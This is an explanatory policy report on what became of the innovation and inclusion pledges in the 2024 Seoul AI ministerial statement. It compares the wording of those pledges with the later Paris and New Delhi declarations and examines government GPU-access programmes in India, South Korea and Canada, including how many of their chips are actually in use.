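# What became of the innovation and inclusion pledges in the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement

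## What ministers promised in Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is a short, non-binding text on artificial intelligence. Ministers from 27 countries and a European Union representative adopted it in Seoul on 22 May 2024. Its three main parts cover safety, innovation and inclusivity. The safety part received most of the press coverage. The innovation and inclusivity parts contain promises about access to AI for small firms and researchers, AI education, and work with developing countries.

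The Seoul summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted together, was the second in a series. The British government had hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and had kept it mostly to the dangers of the most advanced AI models. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration there, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) calls the first major international declaration on AI safety with both American and Chinese signatures. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, credits Seoul with adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. It also reports critics' complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive, and grants that the complaint has some merit.

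Two texts from Seoul have similar names. Leaders adopted the first, the Seoul Declaration, at a virtual meeting on 21 May. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it next to the ministers' text. The declaration's signatories were the EU and ten rich countries: the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The leaders called for more international cooperation on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and attached a separate statement on the science of AI safety. The ministers met in person the next day and adopted the longer and more detailed Seoul Ministerial Statement.

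### Who signed

The ministers' list is much wider than the leaders'. By region, the signatories were:

- **Europe:** France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the European Union
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **The Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
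- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- **The Americas:** Canada, Chile, Mexico and the United States

China took part in the talks but did not sign the statement, as Landi (2024) reported that day in the *Independent* article *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*.

*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' sessions. Nine of the 27 signatory countries are not among them: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. The list covers only "main" participants, so some of the nine may have sent junior officials. Still, several of the countries with most to gain from the inclusion pledges seem to have played little part in the meeting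 that adopted them.

None of the signatories took on a legal duty. According to the US legal memorandum *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, governments have long used joint statements to make political commitments to one another without creating legal obligations, and whether a statement is binding depends on the parties' intent as shown by its language. The verbs in such a text are therefore the main evidence of what the parties intended.

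### The promises, sorted by verb

Diplomats choose these verbs carefully, and researchers have an established method for grading them. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored governments on their summit promises since 1996. Its rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). The table applies them to paragraphs 2.1 to 2.4 (innovation) and 3.1 to 3.3 (inclusivity) of the Seoul text.

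| Ministers' verb | What they attached it to | Weight under the Toronto rules |
|---|---|---|
| "are committed to" | An environment for innovation, with access to AI-related resources for small firms, startups and universities (2.3); resources for researchers (2.3); AI education, including capacity-building (3.2); advancing AI, with global problems in view (3.3) | Strong |
| "intend to" | AI adoption in manufacturing, logistics and finance (2.2); joint work on inclusive AI development (3.1) | Counts as a commitment |
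| "seek to" | Benefits of AI for all (3.1); cultural and linguistic diversity (3.2); developing countries' part in governance talks (3.3) | Counts as a commitment |
| "encourage" | Attention to energy and resource use; low-power chips and greener data centres (2.4) | Sometimes counts |
| "welcome" | Joint efforts to explore retraining for workers (2.4) | Does not count |
| "recognize" | Governments' role in funding AI research and skills (2.1); equitable sharing of benefits (3.1); research and talent cooperation with developing countries (3.2) | Weak or none |

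Some evidence suggests that the verbs matter. The Global Governance Program reports scores for 21 promises from the G7's 1996 summit in Lyon. Members' compliance averaged 78% on the 12 promises with strong verbs and 60% on the nine with weak ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one summit of a small group of countries.

Ministers "committed" to four things, all in loose terms. In the first, they promised to support a good environment for innovation by "facilitating access to AI-related resources" for smaller companies, startups, academia, universities "and even individuals", while respecting intellectual property. They did not define "AI-related resources". The phrase most naturally covers computing power, data, models and tools, so either a national supercomputer open to startups or a website with free data sets would fit the pledge. The second commitment, to researchers,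 uses the same phrase and also covers the responsible use of AI in creative work.

On global problems, the ministers committed to "supporting and promoting advancements in AI technologies". Paragraph 3.3 mentions climate change, health, food and energy security and education only as reasons for this commitment. On a literal reading, a government could therefore keep the promise by subsidising AI for online advertising.

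Other parts of the statement only record what ministers "recognized". Before the summit, the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gave the goal under inclusivity as championing the equitable sharing of AI's opportunities and benefits. In the final text, ministers recognized that the benefits "should be shared equitably", which is a view about what should happen, not a commitment. On developing countries, they recognized a need for more cooperation in joint research and talent development but did not undertake to provide any. The only mention of money in these two parts, a line in paragraph 2.1 about prioritising financial investment, also describes a role of governments that ministers "recognize".

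Press summaries tended to promote the weak verbs. Asia Business Daily's *"Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted* had the statement "ensuring equitable sharing of AI benefits". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* listed the participation of developing countries in governance among the things governments had committed to, where the ministers wrote "seek". (The same article did remark that the statement lacked specificity.)

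### Two phrases that summaries get wrong

Ministers committed to promoting AI education, "contributing to bridging AI and digital divides between and within countries". The AI divide is the gap in access to AI and in the means to build, adapt and govern it. Ministers expected education to narrow this gap somewhat, but they did not promise to close it, although they are commonly said to have done so. The confusion may come from the leaders' Seoul Declaration of the day before, which has the more direct phrase "to bridge" the divides, though there the leaders only called for cooperation towards that goal.

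Capacity-building usually means helping a country become better able to develop, use or govern AI itself, through training, computing power, data or institutions. The Seoul statement uses the term once, as a means of promoting AI education. It doesn't commit any rich signatory to giving a poorer one computing power. Paragraph 2.3 offers access to resources but names firms, universities and individuals, not other countries. Paragraph 3.2 mentions divides between countries but offers education.

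The other term is "resilience". On the day of the meeting it meant what it sounds like, protecting society from the harms of AI. According to the official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ministers' second session was about resilience against AI's "most negative impacts", with energy, jobs, misinformation and bias as examples. Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* quotes Lee, South Korea's science minister, opening the meeting with a similar call for resilience against AI's adverse effects and side effects.

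The final text is narrower. In paragraph 2.4 ministers recognized the importance of sustainability and resilience "in the ecosystem for AI innovation", and the text that follows covers energy use, low-power chips, cleaner data centres and retraining. The statement no longer mentions misinformation or bias. It kept the chips, probably because South Korea has a large semiconductor industry. The country's science ministry said that the statement included the South Korean vision for low-power chips, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024). Most of paragraph 2.4 is also addressed to companies. Under the Toronto rules a commitment has to bind the governments that make it, so encouraging companies to buy efficient chips barely qualifies.

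### Strong verbs, no dates

The AI Seoul Summit statement uses the word "committed" four times, always in the parts on innovation and inclusivity. On safety, the ministers used the softer verbs "recognize", "plan", "aim" and "resolve". Judged by their verbs alone, the promises on innovation and inclusion were firmer than those on safety.

Only two deliverables in the statement have dates, and both concern safety. Ministers planned to work out at what point the risks from an advanced AI model become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also looked forward to the final version of an international scientific report on AI safety before the same meeting. The British hosts' account of the outcome, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (UK government, 2024), leads with risk thresholds and gives innovation and inclusivity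 one short paragraph.

No innovation or inclusion pledge has a budget, a deadline, a responsible body or a duty to report. The closest thing to a deadline is in paragraph 3.3, which mentions the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which run to 2030. The Toronto coders would accept that as a timetable, but 2030 is the deadline for the goals, and the sentence is only about encouraging developing countries to join discussions. The leaders' annex on safety science, also from Seoul, includes an intention to "report progress", but the innovation and inclusion pledges have no equivalent.

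Sixteen AI companies also made safety commitments at the Seoul summit, including one to publish their plans for handling severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. After the deadline, a civil-society group found that six companies had met the commitments in full, four had met them in part, and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The ministers' pledge of "facilitating access" could not be checked this way because it had no deadline.

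No one was responsible for checking whether the pledges were kept. The summits had no permanent secretariat, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) described them as improvised and recommended meetings between summits to track earlier commitments. It was only after the New Delhi summit of February 2026 that Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil-society groups, promised in *Building Momentum* to track what governments had agreed at each summit, including Seoul.

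### Three tests of a kept promise

Because the pledges are so loose, judging whether governments kept them means asking separately whether they repeated the promises, whether they acted on them, and whether they acted because of Seoul or for unrelated reasons.

- **Restatement:** a signatory puts its name to similar words in a later declaration.
- **Follow-up:** after 22 May 2024, a signatory starts or enlarges a programme, budget or law that does what the pledge describes.
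- **Attribution:** there is evidence that the follow-up happened because of the Seoul pledge and would not have happened anyway.

A signatory can restate the pledge on AI education without carrying it out. For example, its government might join a later summit declaration that includes a paragraph on AI skills and digital literacy. This takes only a signature, and it shows that the subject is still on the agenda.

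Suppose that in 2025 the same government opens a fund to train 5,000 teachers to use and explain AI, or pays for AI courses at universities in a poorer country. Either would count as follow-up. A minister's speech would not, nor would a training scheme that had run unchanged since 2022, however well it matched the pledge. The Global Governance Program is more lenient about speeches, since it treats official reaffirmation as the weakest grade of compliance, but it also requires new or altered effort after the summit.

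It is much harder to show that the summit caused a government to act. The Toronto researchers don't require this. They can count a government as compliant even if it fulfils a promise by chance, although evidence of a causal link adds weight. That is reasonable for grading governments, but it leaves open whether the summit made any difference. For the teacher-training fund, a budget paper that gave the Seoul pledge as a reason would be some evidence, but not conclusive, because officials often cite international commitments to support plans they already had. Better evidence would be that the government had no such plan before May 2024, or that it had rejected one and changed its mind after the summit. A comparison with countries that never signed would also help. China sent delegates but made no pledge, and if it and other non-signatories expanded AI education just as fast over the same years,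 the summit would be a poor explanation for what the signatories did.

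## How the pledges returned in Paris and New Delhi

Restatement is the easiest of the three tests to apply, because the hosts of each later summit published a declaration with a list of names. France and India jointly chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. Both summits produced non-binding declarations, and most Seoul signatories endorsed both, but the promises changed. The Paris signatories went further than the Seoul ministers on help for developing countries. The New Delhi endorsers covered many subjects, but with much weaker verbs.

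### The four themes, text by text

The Seoul ministers had committed to helping small firms, startups, universities and individuals get access to AI-related resources. The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris statement; AI Action Summit, 2025) lists "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" first among six priorities. It doesn't specify who should get access, or to what. It favours open models, which outsiders can download and adapt. The Seoul ministers had not mentioned open models.

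In New Delhi, the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) recognised the importance of affordable access to AI resources for "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". This extends the Seoul pledge, which offered access to firms and researchers but not to other countries. However, the new pledge is weaker, because its endorsers only "recognize the importance" of access, whereas the Seoul ministers were "committed" to it.

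On innovation, the Paris signatories added a concern about "avoiding market concentration". The Seoul ministers had promised to help small firms but had not named the dominance of large ones as a problem. The New Delhi endorsers dropped this concern and wrote about "wide-scale adoption" and open-source applications "where appropriate". The Seoul ministers had also promised to safeguard intellectual property. In Paris it became one of many topics for global discussion, and it does not appear in the New Delhi declaration.

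Sustainability became one of the six priorities in Paris, with some initiatives on AI's energy use. In Seoul, the ministers had mostly just encouraged companies to pursue it. The Paris participants also wrote that they had discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time". This is hard to reconcile with Seoul, where energy was on the ministers' programme and in their final text. The phrase may mean only that Paris was the first summit to discuss energy with companies and civil society present. The New Delhi endorsers "underscore the importance" of energy-efficient AI and add that affordable systems may expand access.

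The Paris statement went furthest beyond Seoul's on capacity-building. The Seoul ministers had tied it to AI education. The Paris signatories stressed the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build their own AI capacities. They also named the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator as a way to deliver some of this. A footnote to the French text, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists the platform's nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Six of them had signed in Seoul. The other signatories made no specific commitments, and the statement includes no budget for the platform.

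The New Delhi endorsers wrote at some length about skills, from AI literacy to the training of public officials, but the phrases "developing countries", "capacity-building" and "digital divide" do not appear in their declaration. The omission is odd because India presented the meeting as the first in the series to be hosted in the Global South, the usual name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Press summaries again used stronger wording than the original. The Indian news agency IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) that the declaration underscored that AI's benefits must be "equitably shared", but the endorsers wrote only that they should be "shared by humanity".

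### The Charter and the Commons

Most of what is new in the New Delhi declaration is in separate frameworks that the endorsers "take note of". In United Nations drafting, that phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The endorsers used it six times, and the word "voluntary" ten times. Under the Toronto rules, even "welcome" does not count as a commitment, so "take note of" would hardly count as one.

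Two of the frameworks bear directly on the Seoul pledges. One is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, where "diffusion" means the spread of a technology into ordinary use. Its endorsers describe it as non-binding and say it is meant to promote access to "foundational AI resources", support innovation that suits local needs, and strengthen AI ecosystems. They did not define "foundational AI resources", just as the Seoul ministers had not defined their own phrase.

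The other, the Global AI Impact Commons, is meant to help governments and others copy and expand uses of AI that have already worked elsewhere. For example, a health ministry could use it to find a tool that reads chest X-rays well in another region, adapt it and put it into its own clinics. A country with little computing power could benefit fairly quickly, but it would still be using systems that others had built. The Charter is closer to what Seoul promised because it is about the means of building AI. The endorsers named no donor, sum or deadline for either one.

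Negotiators had settled this soft wording before the summit began, so any watering down happened before the ministers met in New Delhi. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a revised draft, dated 10 February 2026, for member states' delegations. That draft already has every "take note" and every "voluntary", and differs from the final version only in small corrections of language.

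### Seoul remembered for safety

The Paris signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments from those meetings. They did not mention the ministers' pledges on innovation and inclusivity, even though those pledges were much closer to the Paris agenda than the safety work was. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the new statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. This fairly describes the sequence of summits, but it is not evidence that anyone had the Seoul inclusion pledges in mind. The New Delhi endorsers did not name any earlier summit.

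Governments often cite an earlier promise when they act on it, but here the same governments wrote about the same themes nine months later without citing the Seoul statement. This makes it harder to attribute the later language to Seoul. The themes were also widespread by then. The Paris statement listed UN resolutions, the Global Digital Compact, the African Union's AI strategy and the work of the G7 and G20 as existing initiatives, and any of these could have supplied the language on digital divides.

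### Who signed again

Of the 27 Seoul countries, 21 signed in Paris and 25 endorsed the declaration in New Delhi. Twenty did both.

| Seoul signatories | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes |
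| Nigeria | Yes | No |
| Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, United Kingdom, United States | No | Yes |
| Türkiye | No | No |
| European Union | Yes | Yes |

The Paris figure would fall to 20 without the United Arab Emirates, whose signature is uncertain. The country is on the list that the French president's office issued on the day and on the copy that Canada's government published, but not on a longer list from Iceland's government. The French list has 60 names, made up of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. A day later, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed a figure of 61 to the president's office, so the office probably revised its list at least once.

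The New Delhi total also grew after the meeting. India's electronics ministry counted 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, IANS reported. India's foreign ministry now lists 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Nigeria and Türkiye are still not on the list. Nigeria was a founding member of the Paris platform, so opposition to the inclusion agenda seems unlikely to explain its absence.

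RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the London defence think tank, says that several Bletchley countries besides Britain and the US refused to sign in Paris, but it does not name them. They could be Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which were all at Bletchley and are missing from the Paris signatories. But these four may not have refused, as they could simply have lacked instructions from home.

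The number of countries that signed later without having signed in Seoul is more striking than the absences. China, Brazil, Norway, Senegal and many others did so in both Paris and New Delhi. If countries that made no promise in Seoul endorse the later texts as readily as those that did, the later signatures are poor evidence of commitment to the Seoul pledges.

### Why Britain and the United States stayed out of Paris

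In a July 2025 letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the UK had agreed with much of the declaration but had not signed it because the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". A government spokesperson had used nearly the same words when the UK declined to sign, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following the US, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest".

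Neither objection concerns access, skills or developing countries. Some observers found them weak. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, welcomed the refusal and linked it to the industry's growing need for energy, a reason the government had not given.

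The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, reported that the US government declined to set out its reasons. The closest thing to an explanation is US Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also offered other countries partnership with the US. He did not mention the Paris statement in those passages.

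CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says the US reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI cites a *Times* report that the US had demanded that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published statement leaves out existential risk but mentions both the environment and the UN.

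Going by these reports, the American refusal matters more for the Seoul pledges than the British one. An American representative had signed the Seoul text, which has "inclusivity" in its title, under President Biden. Nine months later, under President Trump, that word was apparently part of the reason the United States refused to sign the Paris statement.

### What differed in New Delhi

Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a Brookings commentary, notes that the declaration repeatedly uses the words "voluntary" and "non-binding", and suggests that the Trump administration may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global rules. That can only be part of the explanation, because the Paris statement wasn't binding either.

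The vocabulary probably mattered more. The Paris statement uses the terms "inclusive", "diversity", "gender equality", "environment", "governance" and "United Nations", none of which appears in the New Delhi declaration. The declaration refers instead to "respecting national sovereignty". Almost everything the US had reportedly objected to was already gone by the draft of 10 February. It is unclear whether American negotiators asked for this or Indian drafters anticipated the objections.

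American policy had not softened. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House science and technology director told delegates that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy.

Britain's change of mind is harder to explain from the texts. By the UK's own standard, the New Delhi text should have been worse than the Paris one, because it avoided global governance altogether and did not mention national security. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) set out British aims for the summit, including benefits "not just in advanced economies but in every corner of the world". These aims would have fitted the Paris statement equally well. Britain's position matched America's at both summits,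 which is consistent with the suspicion that Downing Street denied, but two summits are too few to settle it.

### Refusing Paris and keeping the Seoul pledges

Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration but did not abandon the promises made in Seoul. Twycross noted that it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Sustainability was one of the Seoul innovation themes. Outlook India's *UK Champions AI For Global Growth At New Delhi Summit* (2026) reports that a year later Britain announced new AI programmes for Africa and Asia, including an African language hub, which suggests that it had not given up on inclusion.

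The US has dropped the Seoul statement's language of fairness but kept a commercial version of its promise of access. Kratsios attacked "equity" as a policy aim, contradicting the Seoul ministers' view that AI's benefits "should be shared equitably". Yet in the same speech he warned that developing countries were falling behind developed ones at a critical moment, held back by the cost of AI infrastructure and a shortage of technical skill. He was describing the AI divide in different terms. He then announced finance and volunteer experts to help with both barriers. The help is for countries that import American chips, models and cloud services, so it also promotes American exports.

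### Did the wider agenda push out safety?

Many people who had welcomed the Bletchley summit left Paris angry. In the RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations presented work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the new *International AI Safety Report* was discussed in a back room. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign the statement, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", as CSIS reported.

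The Paris statement supports much of this. The signatories did not mention thresholds for severe risk, although the Seoul ministers had wanted proposals on them by then. The only risks they pledged to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". The statement does have a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", though with little in it, so CSIS slightly overstates the case in writing that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

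Defenders of the wider agenda had a different idea of whom the summits were for. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* reported that people the organisers had consulted around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a say in its design and governance. A press kit is weak evidence of world opinion, but Brookings also attributes the turn from safety towards the spread of AI to a widespread fear of exclusion, whether by cost, regulation or systems that do not fit local needs. A government worried about being left out has less to gain from a summit about the most advanced models, which a few companies in a few countries build.

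The hosts also denied that a broad agenda meant neglecting safety. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* described seven months of work by a group of 29 states, with companies and civil-society organisations. That work took a "broad lens" and included safety frameworks. The Wire reported that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and the summit's co-host, called in Paris for "governance and standards" to manage risks.

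The two camps disagree about whether one summit can handle both safety and inclusion. In a RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that mixing extreme risks with inclusion and social harms would dilute the results on all of them, and that safety needed a separate process. He noted that the UN, the OECD and the G20 were already working on sharing AI's benefits when Bletchley began. The Seoul summit is some evidence against his view, since its ministers took on innovation and inclusivity and still produced safety plans with dates.

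The evidence suggests that the race for investment and the change of government in Washington did more to crowd out safety in Paris than the pledges to poorer countries did. Announcements of investment in Europe dominated the summit: €109 billion for AI in France and a €200 billion European programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself blamed "boosterism" and a political realignment after the American election, and observed that discussion of AI's present harms was muted too. If the *Times* report is accurate, American negotiators wanted both existential risk and the environment left out of the document.

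## Innovation pledges: access to computing, skills and efficient AI

South Korea, India and Canada have all put public money into the main innovation pledge from Seoul, which was access to AI-related resources for small firms, startups, universities and individuals. Most of the money goes on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI. Training a large model can take thousands of GPUs for months, which few startups or universities can afford at market prices. However, the Indian and Canadian programmes grew out of decisions made before the summit, and many of the South Korean and Indian chips have stood idle.

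### Three programmes for access to computing

India's Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit (Sahdev, 2026, *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*). The mission has ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time) to spend over five years, more than 40% of it on computing. The government mostly approves private cloud companies, sends users to them and pays part of the bill, instead of buying chips itself. Startups, small firms, researchers, universities and government bodies can apply (Singh, 2026, *India's AI compute race*). Because the mission predates the summit, only its growth might count as follow-up to Seoul. The government first aimed for 10,000 GPUs and now offers more than 38,000.

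South Korea's programme is the closest match to the pledge. Early in 2025 the science ministry said it would acquire about 10,000 GPUs that year, according to Silicon UK's *South Korea To Buy 10,000 GPUs For National AI Hub*. In May a supplementary budget funded the purchase of 13,000 GPUs for about 1.46 trillion won ($1.1 billion). Most of them were for the government to distribute. The ministry invited applications in December. It offered the chips free to universities and research institutes, and to companies at 5–10% of the market price, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*.

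Canada's government began consulting on an AI Compute Access Fund on 26 June 2024, five weeks after the Seoul summit. It launched the fund in March 2025, with up to CAD300 million to help small and medium-sized firms pay for computing, according to the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025). The timing alone doesn't show that the fund was a response to Seoul, because the government had already set aside CAD2.4 billion for AI in its April 2024 budget, a month before the summit.

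Access to data has had less money and attention. India's shared platform, AIKosh, held 7,541 data sets and 273 AI models by February 2026, according to the government's press office, PIB. It had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads by the end of 2025. That is about 2.4 downloads per user, so use seems light.

### Many of the chips are idle

Governments like to announce how many GPUs they have secured. Figures for how many are working are harder to come by, and much lower.

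| | South Korea, September 2026 | India, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the programme | 10,104 | 33,099 |
| Assigned to users | 10,104 | 12,638 |
| In use | about 5,200 | 7,418 |
| Share of the programme's GPUs in use | 52% | 22% |

The South Korean figures are from Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, which cites the news agency Newsis and its industry sources. The Indian figures are weaker evidence because they come from the blog veda.ng, which took them from an *Economic Times* report about a letter from IndiaAI to its cloud providers. In a later count, 21,986 of 38,183 Indian GPUs (58%) were assigned, so demand is probably growing, though assigned GPUs aren't necessarily in use.

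The idle South Korean chips are surprising because applicants had asked for far more than the ministry could supply. In the first round they requested 13,712 GPUs and the ministry granted 4,224, the news site DigitalToday reported in March 2026. Applicants probably asked for more than they needed because the chips were free or nearly free. Some teams may also have received chips before they had the data or engineers to use them.

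The South Korean government seems to suspect the same thing. For 2027 it has 16,832 GPUs to allocate, including those from the 2025 budget, and it will check whether applicants have training data and operating staff. It will also take back GPUs that a project uses less than 20% of the time for two months in a row, unless the project can justify the low use. 이 (2026) reported these rules, which come from the agency that runs the scheme, in *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분* for ZDNet Korea.

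In India, a senior official admitted that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government is therefore likely to encourage the cloud companies to sell computing time worldwide at commercial rates. This would keep the companies profitable until Indian demand picks up, but chips that the government counts as part of its access programme could then be serving foreign firms. The government is also tendering for 10,000 more GPUs, and this time it will buy five years of computing time in advance.

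Price is part of the problem. Officials advertise a low rate of about ₹65 an hour, but according to veda.ng, it applies to entry-level chips. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training large models, cost ₹153 an hour on demand in the May 2025 tender. Users told Singh about other problems. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, said the seven-day limit on leases creates "real operational risk" for firms adapting a model. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, cited past breakdowns at an Indian supercomputer and a lack of data in Indian languages.

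Spending in India has also lagged far behind the mission's ₹10,372 crore budget. By 9 February 2026, nearly two years into the five-year mission, the body that runs it had received ₹401 crore, or 3.9% of the total, according to a parliamentary answer that veda.ng cites. The subsidies have since reached about ₹761 crore. The government pays only when people use the chips, so low spending doesn't prove that the mission has failed, but the budget is a poor measure of the help that startups and researchers have received.

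### Who gets the computing

In South Korea's first round, universities received 62% of the chips, companies 30% and research institutes 7%. The ministry then opened another call for applications, offering 4,000 GPUs to industry, including small companies and startups, and said it would favour applicants outside the Seoul region in future.

In India, government bodies ran 78 of the 190 projects that the India AI Mission had approved by March 2026, more than any other group. Startups and small firms ran 46, and researchers and universities ran 27, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). The pledge was not about giving governments access to their own programmes, although a public hospital or language institute may use the computing very well.

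Counting projects also hides how unequal the shares are. The government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). One startup, Sarvam AI, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months to build a large language model. If those chips ran around the clock, that comes to about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for the 237 projects. (The government presumably counts its support for large models separately.)

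Indian experts disagree about whether this concentration is a mistake. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY told Singh that India should give its subsidised GPUs to "a few deserving players", because the benefits of scale are so large for the most advanced models. Subbarao would guarantee a basic allocation to researchers working on Indian languages and safety, and worries that a first-come, first-served system rewards institutions good at writing proposals. Balaji's approach may well produce better Indian models, but Subbarao's is closer to the ministers' promise of access for "even individuals".

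South Korea will face a similar choice at its National AI Computing Center, a joint venture with a group of companies led by Samsung SDS. Builders broke ground in August 2026, and the centre should have 15,000 advanced chips by 2028. The ministry has promised companies, universities and researchers a "reasonable" price (서, 2026, *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*). But the government has not published its rules for discounts or its safeguards for the public interest, and critics say this makes it hard for parliament to check what the public will get for its money (김, 2026, *정부, 국가AI컴퓨팅센터 할인 기준·공공성 확보 장치 '비공개'*). Without those rules, it is impossible to tell whether a small startup will be able to afford to use the centre.

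### Retraining workers

On retraining, the ministers only "welcomed" efforts to explore what could be done, which is hardly a pledge. India has the largest training figure. Its national vocational scheme, PMKVY, had trained 2.58 million people and certified 1.54 million by July 2025, according to Bose (2025), in *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*. But the scheme dates from 2015 and AI is only one of its many subjects, so we can infer almost nothing about AI skills from the total.

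The IndiaAI Mission's skills programme, FutureSkills, is much smaller. It has ₹883 crore and targets more than 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students, according to veda.ng. It had 27 teaching labs running and had identified 543. The programme could help with India's shortage of AI specialists, but most of the people it targets are students, whereas the Seoul text is about helping the existing workforce adapt.

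### A 94% score on a different promise

The G7 Research Group has graded governments on a related promise. At their summit in Apulia, Italy, in June 2024, three weeks after Seoul, the G7 leaders promised to try to make AI promote inclusion and equal opportunities at work. All seven countries and the EU had also signed the Seoul statement. Rudolph and MacKellar gave France a score of 0, for partial compliance, and everyone else +1, for full compliance. The average was 94%.

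The test behind this result was easy to pass. A government earned full marks if it took at least four "strong actions" in the eleven months after the summit, such as funding research on AI and jobs or setting up a retraining programme. One to three strong actions, or several weak ones such as attending meetings, earned a 0. The analysts did not require evidence that anyone had found a job or learned a skill.

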